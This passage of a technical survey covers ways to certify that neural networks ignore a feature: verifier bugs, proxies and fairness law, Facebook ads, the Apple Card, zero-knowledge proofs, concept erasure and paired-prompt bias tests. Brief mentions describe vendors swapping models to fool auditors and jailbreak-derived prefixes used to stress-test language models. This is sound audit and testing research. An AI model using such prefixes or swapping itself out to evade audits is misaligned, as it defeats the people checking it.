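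Changing the final −15 to −16 would make the network ignore its entire input, because even 16 matches would then give 0. Random tests and gradients would almost certainly give the same results for both versions. A verifier could certify the altered version from its last two layers alone, since each byte adds at most 1 to the total.

### Hidden counterexamples for verifiers

Verifiers can also give false assurance if their code contains a bug. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from the 2023 verification contest, in which the verifier Marabou reported proofs of every property in a set of tests on vision transformers. No other tool found a counterexample, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver.

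To catch such errors, Zhou and colleagues built networks with counterexamples that they knew about but that verifiers would struggle to find. The claims concern local robustness in a small box around a given input. Zhou and colleagues planted the counterexamples as follows:

1. They generated random inputs with random labels, and for half of them picked a random point near the edge of the box to serve as the counterexample.
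2. They trained the network to misclassify that point by a small margin, and to classify correctly every other point that a standard attack could find. A larger margin would have made the counterexample easier to find.
3. They attacked the finished network with much stronger settings, including 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, and discarded every case in which an attack succeeded.

This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks. In one network with 25 inputs, the planted points were on average 0.00026 from a correctly classified point, in a box 1 unit wide. A cube that extends 0.00026 in every direction fills about 10^−82 of that box, so random sampling would have almost no chance of landing in it.

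The table shows how many of the 206 false claims each verifier "proved". Two of the tools let the user choose whether to split on nodes or inputs.

| Verifier | False proofs | Networks affected | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 10 splitting on nodes, 7 on inputs | average pooling | developers fixed the bug |
| NeuralSAT | 10 splitting on nodes, 4 on inputs | average pooling | developers fixed the bug |
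| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | tanh, vision transformers | cause unknown |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | none | does not support the transformers |
| PyRAT | 0 | none | does not support the transformers |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT made the same mistake because both use a library called auto_LiRPA to compute bounds. An average-pooling layer replaces each patch of values with its average, and the library assumed that the step from one patch to the next always equals the patch's width. When it didn't, the library computed wrong bounds without any warning. If two verifiers agree on a proof, an auditor should therefore check whether they share code before counting them as independent evidence. The same bug could have affected a proof of non-dependence, since a twin network contains the same layers as the original.

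Marabou's developers suspect a problem in its connection to Gurobi, a commercial optimization program, but Zhou and colleagues report no confirmed cause.

PyRAT's record of no false proofs should be considered alongside how many cases it certified, because a verifier that certified nothing would have the same record. Among cases without planted counterexamples, in networks with one convolutional layer, PyRAT certified 25%, while α,β-CROWN certified up to 45%. Zhou and colleagues included these cases so that developers couldn't assume that every claim was false. However, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that every case in the benchmark had a counterexample in that year's contest.

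### Which features a robustness proof uses

Banerjee, Singh and Singh (2023), in *Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks*, studied which of a network's internal features a correct proof needs. They started from the ranges that the verifier computes for the nodes in the last hidden layer. They removed nodes by setting their outgoing weights to zero and checked whether the proof still worked, beginning with the nodes with the smallest possible effect. They measured this effect by multiplying the outgoing weight by the largest value in the node's range. A node with a weight of 0.1 and a range of 0 to 5 scores 0.5, so they would remove it before one with a weight of 3 and a range of 0 to 0.2, which scores 0.6.

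They then examined which parts of the image the remaining nodes responded to in networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs. Proofs for standard networks relied on spurious regions, and adversarial training removed only some of these. Certified training, which uses a verifier's bounds during training, produced networks whose proofs used no spurious regions but missed some meaningful ones. Combining the two kinds of training gave the best balance. The pattern did not depend on which verifier they used.

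A robustness proof may rely on an image's background, so a vendor can't cite it as evidence that a classifier ignores the background. Removing a node from the proof also doesn't show that the original network ignores that node. Unlike the other tests, this study has no known right answer, because it depends on people's judgment of which image regions should matter.

### Testing for both errors

SoundnessBench can reveal false assurance but not false alarms, because nobody knows for certain whether its other cases have counterexamples. The Jane Street network has the same limitation unless an auditor also tests the version with −16. BlockMNIST can reveal misleading alarms about information, but an accurate network could not ignore either half of the image.

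According to Ladner and colleagues, another benchmark in the 2026 contest consists of 100 logical formulas translated into ReLU networks, 50 known to have a solution and 50 known to have none. A verifier gives false assurance if it claims a proof for a formula that has a solution, and raises a false alarm if it claims a counterexample for one that has none. Wurm's construction with the extra input t, from the theory section, could turn such formulas into tests of non-dependence.

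The 2026 contest accepted unrefuted proofs even when the benchmark's designers knew the answer. Ladner and colleagues say the organizers will explore using known answers in future contests.

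## Deployed systems from which the feature was removed

Deleting an input feature and retraining the network guarantees that the system does not depend on that feature, as long as no preprocessing step still reads it. But people who ask for such a guarantee often want to know whether the system treats two groups alike. Deletion does not ensure this, because other inputs can carry much of the same information.

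### Proxies

Suppose a lender's applicants belong to two groups of equal size, A and B, and the lender has deleted group membership from the model's inputs. One remaining input, a mark on the applicant's record, is a proxy for group membership because 90% of group A and 10% of group B have it. The model approves applicants who have the mark and rejects the rest.

The model ignores group membership completely, yet it approves 90% of group A and 10% of group B. Anyone who sees a decision can guess the applicant's group with 90% accuracy. A model that used membership directly could have approved everyone in A and no one in B, so removing the input has reduced the largest possible gap in approval rates by only a fifth.

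Ordinary training can easily produce such a model. If loan officers usually approved applicants from group A and refused those from group B, so that the group mark correctly predicts 90% of their decisions, a network trained to reproduce those decisions will follow the mark.

Several weak proxies can be as informative as a strong one. If 15 yes-or-no inputs each match an applicant's group 70% of the time, with independent errors, a majority vote among them matches it 95% of the time. Removing the most obvious proxy may therefore achieve little, and a lender who removed every input correlated with group membership might have nothing left to predict repayment with.

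### Arguments against relying on deletion

In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) call relying on deletion "fairness through blindness". A decision-maker can defeat it by replacing an explicit test for group membership with one that is equivalent in practice. They argue that this can also happen without anyone noticing, especially when decisions draw on years of online activity. For example, deleting the "sex" and "interested in" entries from a man's Facebook profile would almost certainly not hide his sexual orientation, because an informal study had predicted men's orientation from the preferences of their male friends.

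Their alternative starts with a public measure d(x, y) of how different two people are for the task at hand. The model's probabilities of approving x and y may differ by at most d(x, y). Two equally creditworthy applicants would have a distance of 0, so the lender could not approve the one with the mark and refuse the one without it. Exact non-dependence is the special case in which the distance is 0 for records that differ only in the named feature and 1 for all other pairs.

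Agreeing on the measure is difficult. Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organization propose it, and they consider justifying the assumption that such a measure is available one of the hardest parts of their approach. Comparing people from different groups may require human judgment, and it requires knowing which group each person belongs to.

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) instead uses a causal model to define fairness. A prediction is counterfactually fair if its distribution would be the same had the person belonged to a different group. Unlike non-dependence, this definition lets the other inputs change too if the attribute affects them.

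Their example is a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one race also tend to prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. To put numbers on this, let A be 1 for members of that race and 0 for others, let U be aggressiveness, which determines the accident risk, and let R = A + U measure the preference for red. We can compare two ways of setting the price:

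- The price R ignores A exactly, but it charges a member 1 more than an equally aggressive driver of another race.
- The price R − A equals U, so it charges both drivers the same. It fails the test for non-dependence because changing the recorded A changes the price.

Neither property implies the other. In a linear model like this one, ordinary regression on both inputs gives the second price, so leaving out race can make a fair model unfair.

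A causal certificate needs more than the network and the data, however. At least three causal models fit the lending example:

- Membership determines who has the mark, except that a random 10% of people get the opposite value. Changing anyone's membership would then reverse their decision.
- A random 10% of people always have the mark, another 10% never do, and the other 80% follow their group. Changing membership would then reverse 80% of decisions.
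- Membership has no effect on the mark, and the two are correlated because both depend on where a person was born. Changing membership would then reverse no decisions.

All three models produce the same records, so an auditor can't use those records to tell them apart. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that specifying the causal model is a strong assumption.

### Standards that forbid the use itself

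Some legal and moral standards concern what a decision-maker uses, regardless of the results. An applicant may reasonably object to a lender who considers her sex, even if that would raise her credit limit. For such standards, non-dependence is the right test, and unequal outcomes alone don't show a violation. In the lending example, the model ignores membership whether the mark is a history of repaid loans or something irrelevant to repayment.

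Non-dependence still doesn't show what the lender intended, because a lender who chose the mark *because* it picks out group A would have the same certificate as one who chose it innocently.

American law has rules about both the use of prohibited classifications and unequal outcomes. New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) defines disparate treatment as the intentional use of a prohibited classification, such as sex, in lending decisions. Disparate impact means that a neutral policy leads to unequal outcomes for a protected group. A certificate of non-dependence is evidence against disparate treatment but not against disparate impact.

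On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule that removes disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The rule took effect on July 21. It follows a 2025 executive order that told agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their regulations and enforcement, and it ends a standard that dates from 1977, as NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* explains. Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* reports the CFPB's argument that the Act's text contains no language about effects. The bureau had already changed its practice. In supervision and enforcement, it now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

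The change may not last. Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau. In Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule*, former CFPB official Brad Lipton calls the rule an open invitation to discriminate and hopes courts will reject it.

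Other laws still allow disparate impact claims. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) notes that many mortgage lenders still face such claims under the Fair Housing Act, and that state laws have not changed. The new rule matters most for credit cards, personal loans and many car loans. Under federal law, a certificate of non-dependence is therefore more useful to a credit card issuer than to a mortgage lender.

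European Union law restricts both the use of protected traits and the unequal effects of neutral rules. The Racial Equality Directive of 2000 forbids direct discrimination, or treating someone less favorably because of racial or ethnic origin. It also forbids indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. A 2004 directive makes the same distinction for sex in the supply of goods and services. In its 2011 *Test-Achats* ruling, the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers base premiums on sex. An insurer could use a certificate of non-dependence to show that it follows that ruling, but it would have to justify the inputs it kept to answer a claim of indirect discrimination.

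### Facebook's audiences without gender or age

Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool takes a list of people from an advertiser and finds other users who resemble them. In 2018, the National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued Facebook over discrimination in housing ads. Under the 2019 settlement, Facebook built Special Ad Audiences, a second version of the tool for housing, credit and job ads that does not use age, gender, relationship status, religious or political views, school or ZIP code.

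*Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) compared the two tools. The researchers drew lists of 10,000 people from public voter records, choosing the share of men in each list, and gave the same lists to both tools. They showed the resulting audiences the same ad for Google's search engine and used Facebook's statistics to find the gender and age of the people reached.

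Facebook does not report race, so for that comparison they used lists of 900,000 Black and 900,000 white voters in North Carolina. They excluded everyone on one list from an audience, then used the drop in Facebook's estimate of the audience's size to calculate how many of the listed voters had been in it.

| Source audience | What the researchers measured | Lookalike | Special Ad |
|---|---|---|---|
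| All women | women among people reached | 96.1% | 91.2% |
| All men | men among people reached | over 99% | over 95% |
| All Black | listed Black voters in the audience | 61.0% | 62.3% |
| All Black | listed white voters in the audience | 16.0% | 12.3% |
| All white | listed Black voters in the audience | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| All white | listed white voters in the audience | 42.0% | 35.8% |

The gender of the source audience affected who saw the ad almost as much as before, so the remaining inputs still carried information about gender. The results for age were similar. When the source audience was aged 18 to 24, the people reached had an average age of about 22 with either tool.

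The evidence on race is weaker. Sapiezynski and colleagues call these results suggestive because most members of the audiences were not on the voter lists. In the table, listed Black voters were about 5.1 times as likely as listed white voters to be included in the Special Ad audience built from Black voters, compared with 3.8 times for the Lookalike audience. But when the researchers repeated the experiment with 20 new source lists for each race, the skew was slightly smaller in the Special Ad audiences than in the Lookalike audiences.

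This design can't show whether the new tool satisfies non-dependence, because the researchers could not see the tool's inputs or change a user's recorded gender while leaving the rest of the profile alone. They say they do not believe Facebook implemented the tool incorrectly. Their results fit that view, but would also fit a tool that still made some use of gender.

A source list of 10,000 women is also an extreme case, since finding people who resemble them amounts to finding women. The researchers therefore built a Special Ad audience as an employer might, from about 11,000 accounts with Facebook company email addresses, and showed it a job ad. Men made up 88% of the people reached, compared with 54% for an audience built from random Americans.

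A separate part of Facebook's system decides which members of an audience see an ad. When the researchers advertised different jobs to the same roughly balanced audience, 72% of the people who saw the ad for supermarket jobs were women, while 66% of those who saw the ad for artificial intelligence jobs were men. A certificate for the tool that builds the audience would not cover this step.

A later settlement, between Meta and the US Department of Justice in 2022, addressed the second step by regulating outcomes. Meta built a Variance Reduction System to even out the delivery of housing ads. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) tested it with real ads and found that it reduced the disparities but made advertisers pay more for each person reached, so a fixed budget reached fewer people. The settlement's metric is the number of times an ad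 is seen, not the number of people who see it, and Meta may close a gap by showing the ad to fewer people overall. The study's own method increased exposure in every group at a lower cost.

### The Apple Card

In November 2019, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his Apple Card had a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, was legally barred from considering applicants' sex. The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated by reading several thousand pages of records, interviewing applicants who had complained, and running a regression on the applications of nearly 400,000 New Yorkers.

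The Department found no evidence of disparate treatment or disparate impact. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and the bank had a program to ensure that its model did not consider prohibited characteristics. For each person who complained to the Department, the bank could name the factors behind its decision, such as credit score, income or missed payments. Couples who shared their finances often had different credit histories, for example because only one of them was named on the mortgage.

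The Department had access to internal records that the Facebook researchers lacked. But a regression estimates the average difference between women and men after adjusting for other characteristics, which does not test non-dependence. The average difference can be zero for a model that uses sex to raise some women's limits and lower others'. It can differ from zero for a model that ignores sex, if the adjustment leaves out an input correlated with sex.

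The result also depends on which characteristics the analyst adjusts for. In the lending example, applicants with the same mark always get the same decision, so a regression that adjusts for the mark shows no difference between the groups. Without the adjustment, the difference is 80 percentage points. The Department's finding about equivalent credit characteristics is also adjusted, but its report does not give the characteristics it adjusted for or the unadjusted difference between women and men.

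The finding therefore does not rule out unequal outcomes overall. Lenders may lawfully use income, assets and credit history. The New York State Department of Financial Services explains that these factors often reflect past discrimination and can carry it into today's credit scores even when a lender considers nothing else.

### Checking a model from outside

An outsider who can query a model can run a paired test, with the usual confidence limits, but often can't submit suitable pairs. For example, an outsider can't ask a bank to score a real person's credit file twice, changing only the sex. Many systems also return only a decision, which hides small changes in the score.

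The vendor might also cheat by showing the auditor a model that it never uses. Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *FairProof*, warn of model swapping, in which a company uses different models for different customers. They add that conventional audits need a trusted third party and can leak details of a confidential model.

Two cryptographic tools help with these problems. A commitment is a short string that the vendor computes from the weights and publishes. It reveals nothing about the weights, but the vendor can't later substitute different ones without detection. A zero-knowledge proof then lets anyone verify that the committed weights satisfy a stated claim without learning anything else about them.

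It should be simple to prove that a feature's column of weights is all zeros. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) uses a type of commitment that lets the vendor reveal one committed value and prove that it is genuine. A vendor could reveal only the weights in the named feature's column, and everyone would see that they are zero.

A proof for a single applicant is also feasible. The vendor can prove what the committed network outputs for each value of the feature, and the applicant can compare the results. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, can prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in 15 minutes on graphics processors. Comparing two values of a feature would take about half an hour.

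### What zero-knowledge systems have proved

Yadav and colleagues built FairProof to certify the stronger claim that one applicant's decision stays the same for every value of the sensitive features, even if the other features also change by up to a distance ε. For each value of the sensitive features, the algorithm searches outward from the applicant's record until it reaches the boundary between decisions. It reports the shortest distance it finds, or a lower limit on it, as ε.

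As printed, the algorithm never checks that the network makes the same decision for every value of the sensitive features. It would give the best possible certificate to a network that approves all men and refuses all women, because there is no decision boundary to find once the applicant's sex is fixed. The vendor can fix this by also proving what the network decides for each value. Those proofs alone are enough to show that the decision for one applicant doesn't depend on the sensitive features.

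FairProof works only for tiny networks, because the number of regions it may have to search grows exponentially with the number of hidden nodes. PANDA, which Zhong and colleagues presented in August 2026, avoids this with bound propagation. The vendor computes the bounds in the ordinary way and proves only that they are valid, which takes much less work than proving every step of the computation. On a small income network from the FairProof tests, PANDA needed 35 seconds, about half of FairProof's time.

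| System | What it proves | Largest network tested | Time to prove | Time to check | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairProof | the decision is the same for similar people, whatever their sensitive features | hidden layers of 8 and 2 nodes | about 70 seconds per applicant on German credit data | seconds | 43.5 KB on German credit data |
| PANDA | small changes to one input don't change the class | 2.9 million parameters | 4 to 6 minutes | 10 to 14 seconds | 17 to 32 MB |
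| FairZK | an upper limit on the gap between two groups | 47 million parameters | 343 seconds | 16 seconds | 1.2 GB |

PANDA's results for large networks cover only local robustness. A vendor could give it a twin network to prove non-dependence, but PANDA does not split the domain, so its bounds would often be too loose to prove a small tolerance. The proofs apply to a version of the network with rounded numbers, and Zhong and colleagues have shown only by testing that the rounding is harmless. For simplicity, their implementation uses variants of the cryptographic protocols that do not fully hide the weights. They expect the hiding variants to increase the proving time by a small constant factor.

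FairZK addresses how differently a model treats two groups, a question that deleting a feature leaves open. It uses the model's secret weights and public statistics, such as the difference between the groups' averages for each input, to calculate an upper limit on the gap between the groups' average outputs. This gap can never exceed 1, but the limits for the nine neural networks that Zhang and colleagues examined for fairness ranged from about 10 to 2,022, so the proofs are valid but don't rule out any possible gap.

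Zhang and colleagues suggest using the limit to compare the fairness of networks of the same design, since fairer networks had lower limits in their tests. But the limit is only a rough guide. Between two of their income networks, the actual gap fell from 9.5 percentage points to 0.7, while the limit fell only from 57 to 55.

*Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) describes a system called OATH, which instead measures the gap on real data and proves each run of the model. OATH also guarantees that the vendor uses the committed model for the vast majority of customers' queries. It checks a sample of about 7,600 runs, and its measurements can reveal the effect of a proxy, which a proof of non-dependence can't. It takes far more computation. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate of 343,000 seconds, about four days, for a network with 62,000 parameters.

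## Images, text and language models

The certificates so far cover features that enter a network through known inputs. The background of a photograph, the dialect of a letter and a hint in a question have no column of their own in the first layer's weight matrix. Snow in the background of a photograph, for example, can appear at any pixel, and whether a white pixel belongs to the snow depends on the pixels around it. An auditor therefore can't certify that the network ignores such a feature by checking for zero weights, or by building a twin network that varies one input and shares the rest.

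The auditor needs an editing procedure g that changes the feature and nothing else. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be self-consistent, writes the requirement as f(g(x)) = f(x) for every input x. The certificate's reliability depends on g. Suppose a program replaces the snow behind a dog with grass. If it also darkens the dog's fur and the predicted class changes, the auditor can't tell which change mattered. If it leaves a white reflection in the dog's eyes, a network that recognizes snow from the reflection will pass.

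Hints in a prompt are easier to edit, because the auditor can delete the sentence containing the hint without changing any other words. But people can word a hint in many ways, and a test covers only the wordings it includes.

### Pixels that can't change one prediction

For a single picture, a verifier can avoid the editing problem by considering every possible change to a set of pixels. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VERIX*, divide a picture's pixels into two sets. If the pixels in the first set keep their values, no change of up to ε in each of the others can alter the predicted class. Their tool, VeriX, finds the sets as follows:

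1. It ranks the pixels by how much the network's confidence changes when it alters each one, and starts with the least sensitive.
2. It asks a verifier whether the class could change if this pixel and all those already found irrelevant vary by up to ε at the same time.
3. If the verifier proves that it couldn't, the pixel joins the irrelevant set. Otherwise VeriX keeps the pixel fixed from then on.

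The irrelevant pixels vary together in every query, so the final guarantee covers the whole set. Separate certificates for each pixel would not guarantee this, as in the first section's example of a network that returns 1 only when both of its inputs are 1.

The result also depends on the order in which VeriX checks the pixels, because a single input can have many minimal sets of features that determine its class, as shown in the theory section. VeriX may therefore leave a pixel out of the irrelevant set that it would have included under a different order.

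Wu and colleagues tested VeriX on handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, using a network with two hidden layers of 10 nodes and setting ε to 5% of the brightness range. On average, VeriX kept 181 of the 784 pixels fixed and proved the other 77% irrelevant, in about three minutes per picture. When it checked the pixels in random order, it kept 294 fixed. For traffic signs of 32 by 32 pixels and a small convolutional network, it kept 357 of 1,024 pixels fixed, but ε was only 0.5% and each picture took 14 minutes.

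These proofs are much stronger evidence than the explanations produced by Anchors, a popular tool that picks out the image regions that seem to determine the class. Wu and colleagues pasted each of 100 Anchors explanations for traffic signs onto 1,000 other images. The class stayed the same across all 1,000 images for only 15 of the explanations.

VeriX can handle larger networks if its verifier uses only bound propagation. With this method, it took about half an hour per digit on a network with 50,960 ReLU nodes, and almost two and a half hours per traffic sign on one with 106,416. The guarantee remains valid, but a pixel whose status the verifier can't determine has to stay fixed, which raised the number of fixed pixels from 181 to 331 on the small digit network. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma and Urban, 2025) presents a faster algorithm that produces useful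 explanations for networks with hundreds of thousands of nonlinear nodes.

### From one picture to all pictures

A vendor who wants to show that a classifier ignores backgrounds would need a much stronger guarantee than VeriX gives at ε = 5%. That guarantee covers slightly brighter or darker versions of the same background, but not a change from snow to grass. The choice of ε can even make the result meaningless. At ε = 1%, every pixel in one picture of a zero counted as irrelevant, although the network must use some pixels to recognize digits.

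Setting ε to 100% allows any background but makes the proofs much harder. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tried this with VeriX on networks with 200 nodes per hidden layer. VeriX failed on most of the image tasks but did well on medical records, which have far fewer inputs.

Even a proof with ε = 100% would cover only one picture. The pixels that show the background in one photograph may show the dog in the next, so proofs for a thousand photographs do not combine into a claim about all photographs. The background also has a legitimate use in classifying handwritten digits. Wu and colleagues found that VeriX often had to keep black background pixels fixed, because changing those along the left or in the middle to white could turn a 2 into a 0 or a 3.

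### Patches

Researchers who study attacks with stickers or graffiti allow any change, but only within a small patch. *MRCert* (2026) defines the patched versions of a picture as all pictures that match it outside a permitted region. If the network assigns the same class to all of them, its decision for that picture does not depend on the patch.

*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and Kwiatkowska, 2025) considers every possible coloring of a patch at a fixed position. The patches measured between 3 by 3 and 6 by 6 pixels, on 32 by 32 images. The algorithm, PREMAP, uses bound propagation to find sets of colorings that provably preserve the class. It splits the problem into cases by whether nodes are on or off, until those sets cover about 90% of all the colorings that preserve the class. With a ten-minute limit, it finished 358 of 500 cases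 on a convolutional network for traffic signs, compared with 244 for the previous version.

A finished case doesn't prove that the network ignores the specified features, because colorings outside the sets may still change the class. PREMAP also estimates the sets' 90% share of all colorings by sampling, so the proof covers each coloring in the sets but not that share.

Another approach builds the guarantee into the classifier, which predicts a class separately from each of many small regions of the picture and takes a vote. Each vote ignores all pixels outside its region, for the same reason that a network ignores an input with a zero column. Suppose there are 100 votes and a patch can overlap at most 20 regions. If the winning class has 65 votes and the next has 20, the patch can at worst make the result 45 to 40, so the class stays the same wherever the patch is.

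Earlier voting methods fail on large patches, which overlap too many regions. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports that once the patch size reached 96 pixels, these methods could not certify anything about any ImageNet image except that the correct class was among the top 1,000, which is always true because ImageNet has 1,000 classes.

### Using a detector to define the feature

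In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) wanted to prove that a driving network developed by Audi never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. They could not write "the road bends right" as a condition on pixels, so they trained a detector to read the property from one of the network's last layers. A verifier then checked whether any values in that layer could make the detector detect a right bend and the network suggest steering far left.

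The proof of this claim holds only if the car checks while driving that the values in the layer stay within the range seen in training, and if the detector is right. If 10% of pictures show a right bend and the detector misses one in 50 of those, the proof doesn't cover 0.2% of all pictures, and the network could steer the wrong way on any of them.

For some properties, such as traffic in the next lane, the detector did little better than chance. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the network had already discarded this information as unnecessary. If so, the steering could not depend on it. But a detector can also fail because the information is in a form it can't detect.

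### Erasing a concept from internal values

Some methods try to remove the information instead. *LEACE* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) edits a network's internal values, a list of numbers for each input, so that no linear classifier can learn a chosen concept from them. This requires the average list to be the same for every group. For example, erasing gender from the internal values for a set of biographies requires the average for women to equal the average for men.

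Equal average lists are enough because no linear score can then achieve a lower loss than a constant guess, provided the loss is convex, like the one that logistic regression minimizes. For a convex loss, the average loss within a group is at least as large as the loss at the group's average score. Because the score is linear, its average is the score of the group's average list. If both groups have the same average list, they therefore have the same average score c, and giving everyone the score c would produce a loss at least as low.

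Many edits satisfy the condition, including one that replaces every list with zeros. LEACE makes the smallest such edit, measured by average squared distance. It rescales the data so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the directions that correlate with the concept, and then reverses the rescaling. For a yes-or-no concept, it removes at most one direction.

A concept can survive this completely. Suppose the internal values are two numbers a and b, each equally likely to be −1 or 1, and the concept is whether they are equal, a pattern known as XOR. The equal pairs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) average to (0, 0), and so do the unequal pairs (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The averages already match, so LEACE changes nothing. But

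ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(−a − b)

is 2 when a and b are equal and 0 when they aren't, so two hidden nodes recover the concept perfectly.

The example also shows a limit to what the theorem guarantees about linear classifiers. The rule "equal if a + b is above 1" is linear and classifies three of the four pairs correctly, while a constant guess gets only two right. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers convex losses, because the share of correct answers is not a convex loss. Logistic regression, which minimizes a convex loss, would give every pair the same score.

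LEACE also addresses what a network's output can reveal about a group, which is a different claim from non-dependence. It removes one kind of information about the group from the network's internal values. After this removal, changing "he" to "she" in a biography can still change those values and the prediction.

In a test on biographies, LEACE edited the internal values of BERT, a language model, so that logistic regression predicted gender from them no better than guessing. The accuracy of a classifier that predicted people's professions from the same values fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between women and men in the share of professionals it classified correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 when Belrose and colleagues retrained the classifier on the edited values.

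### What nonlinear probes recover

A probe is a classifier trained to read a concept from a network's internal values. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) applied LEACE to four image networks, using face photographs with labels such as "smiling". They measured how often a probe ranks a random photograph with the attribute above one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Linear probes scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE, as the theorem requires, and between 0.538 and 0.554 on new photographs. Small neural network probes scored between 0.863 and 0.903 on the new photographs.

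An audit that uses only linear probes would therefore pass values even when a small network can still recover the attribute from them most of the time. Nearly every practical classifier contains nonlinear layers, so the result for nonlinear probes is usually the relevant one.

He and colleagues also studied chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the sensitive attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube. The two are closely related, with a collapsed lung in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of the rest. The table uses the same measure as before.

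| What the classifier tries to detect | Original values | After LEACE | After TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE made linear diagnosis much worse but left the chest tube fairly easy to detect. Some such conflict is unavoidable, as He and colleagues prove. Suppose a linear score averages 1 point higher for collapsed lungs and, among patients with the same diagnosis, has the same average with and without a tube. Patients with tubes then score 0.77 points higher overall because more of them have collapsed lungs. To close that gap, LEACE has to weaken the score's response to collapsed lungs or lower the scores of patients with tubes relative to others with the same diagnosis, which makes the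 tube detectable within each diagnosis.

The paper's own version, TC-LEACE, equalizes the averages separately within each diagnosis. It keeps most of the accuracy but lets people infer the tube from the diagnosis. Neither version stops nonlinear probes from detecting the tube.

Other researchers have also tried to erase nonlinear information. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports settings in which probes did little better than guessing. Erasure was stronger when the method kept fewer dimensions. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, measured how much useful information is lost during erasure and found that their method preserves more of it in more capable models. These results apply only to the probes that the researchers tried. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can block every nonlinear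 probe without damaging the data, unless someone knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the values could contain the concept in encrypted form.

### Certificates over paired prompts

For language models, the closest equivalent of a formal certificate is a paired test with confidence limits. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for this called LLMCert-B. It takes a set of prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention, adds the same randomly drawn prefix to each, and judges whether the model's responses show bias between the groups. After repeating this with new prefixes, it calculates upper and lower confidence limits on the probability that a set of responses is unbiased.

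Chaudhary and colleagues drew prefixes in three ways: as random token sequences, as mixtures of known jailbreaks (texts written to make a model break its rules), and as small changes to a jailbreak's internal representation. They found that even prefixes that take little computation to produce could expose bias in leading models.

The limits come from the same statistics as the earlier paired tests. If 2 of 50 sets of responses are biased, the standard 95% (Clopper-Pearson) interval for the true rate of bias runs from 0.5% to 13.7%. If none is biased, the upper limit is still 7.1%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when sampling finds no harmful response, the lower limit is zero, so the interval doesn't distinguish a rare behavior from one that never occurs.

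The certificate covers only the chosen prompts and distribution of prefixes. It also depends on a judge to detect bias, because two responses can differ a great deal without being biased, and Chaudhary and colleagues therefore can't just check whether they are identical. Any mistakes by the judge carry over to the certified bounds. *Lumos* (2025) offers a language for writing such certificates as short programs, which at least makes the prompts, distribution and judge explicit. Its examples include counterfactual bias and whether a model reveals private email addresses.

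### Random answers and other edits

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, which complicates any paired test. A model that answers yes half the time for every applicant ignores the applicant's sex, but two runs will disagree half the time. *Compared to What?* (2026) describes recent work that solves this by using the same random numbers for both prompts, which would make the two answers in this example always agree.

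*Compared to What?* also criticizes the usual assumption that any remaining difference is due to the demographic attribute. Language models often change their answers when a prompt is reworded, even if its meaning stays the same, so the auditor should also measure how often ordinary paraphrases change the answer. If swapping "he" for "she" changes 6% of answers and paraphrasing also changes 6%, the model may be no more sensitive to gender than to wording in general.

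This comparison helps to explain why a model failed, but the model still fails, because in 6% of cases the applicant would get a different answer with the other pronoun. A vendor could also meet the paraphrase standard with a model that is unstable in every respect.

### Consistency training

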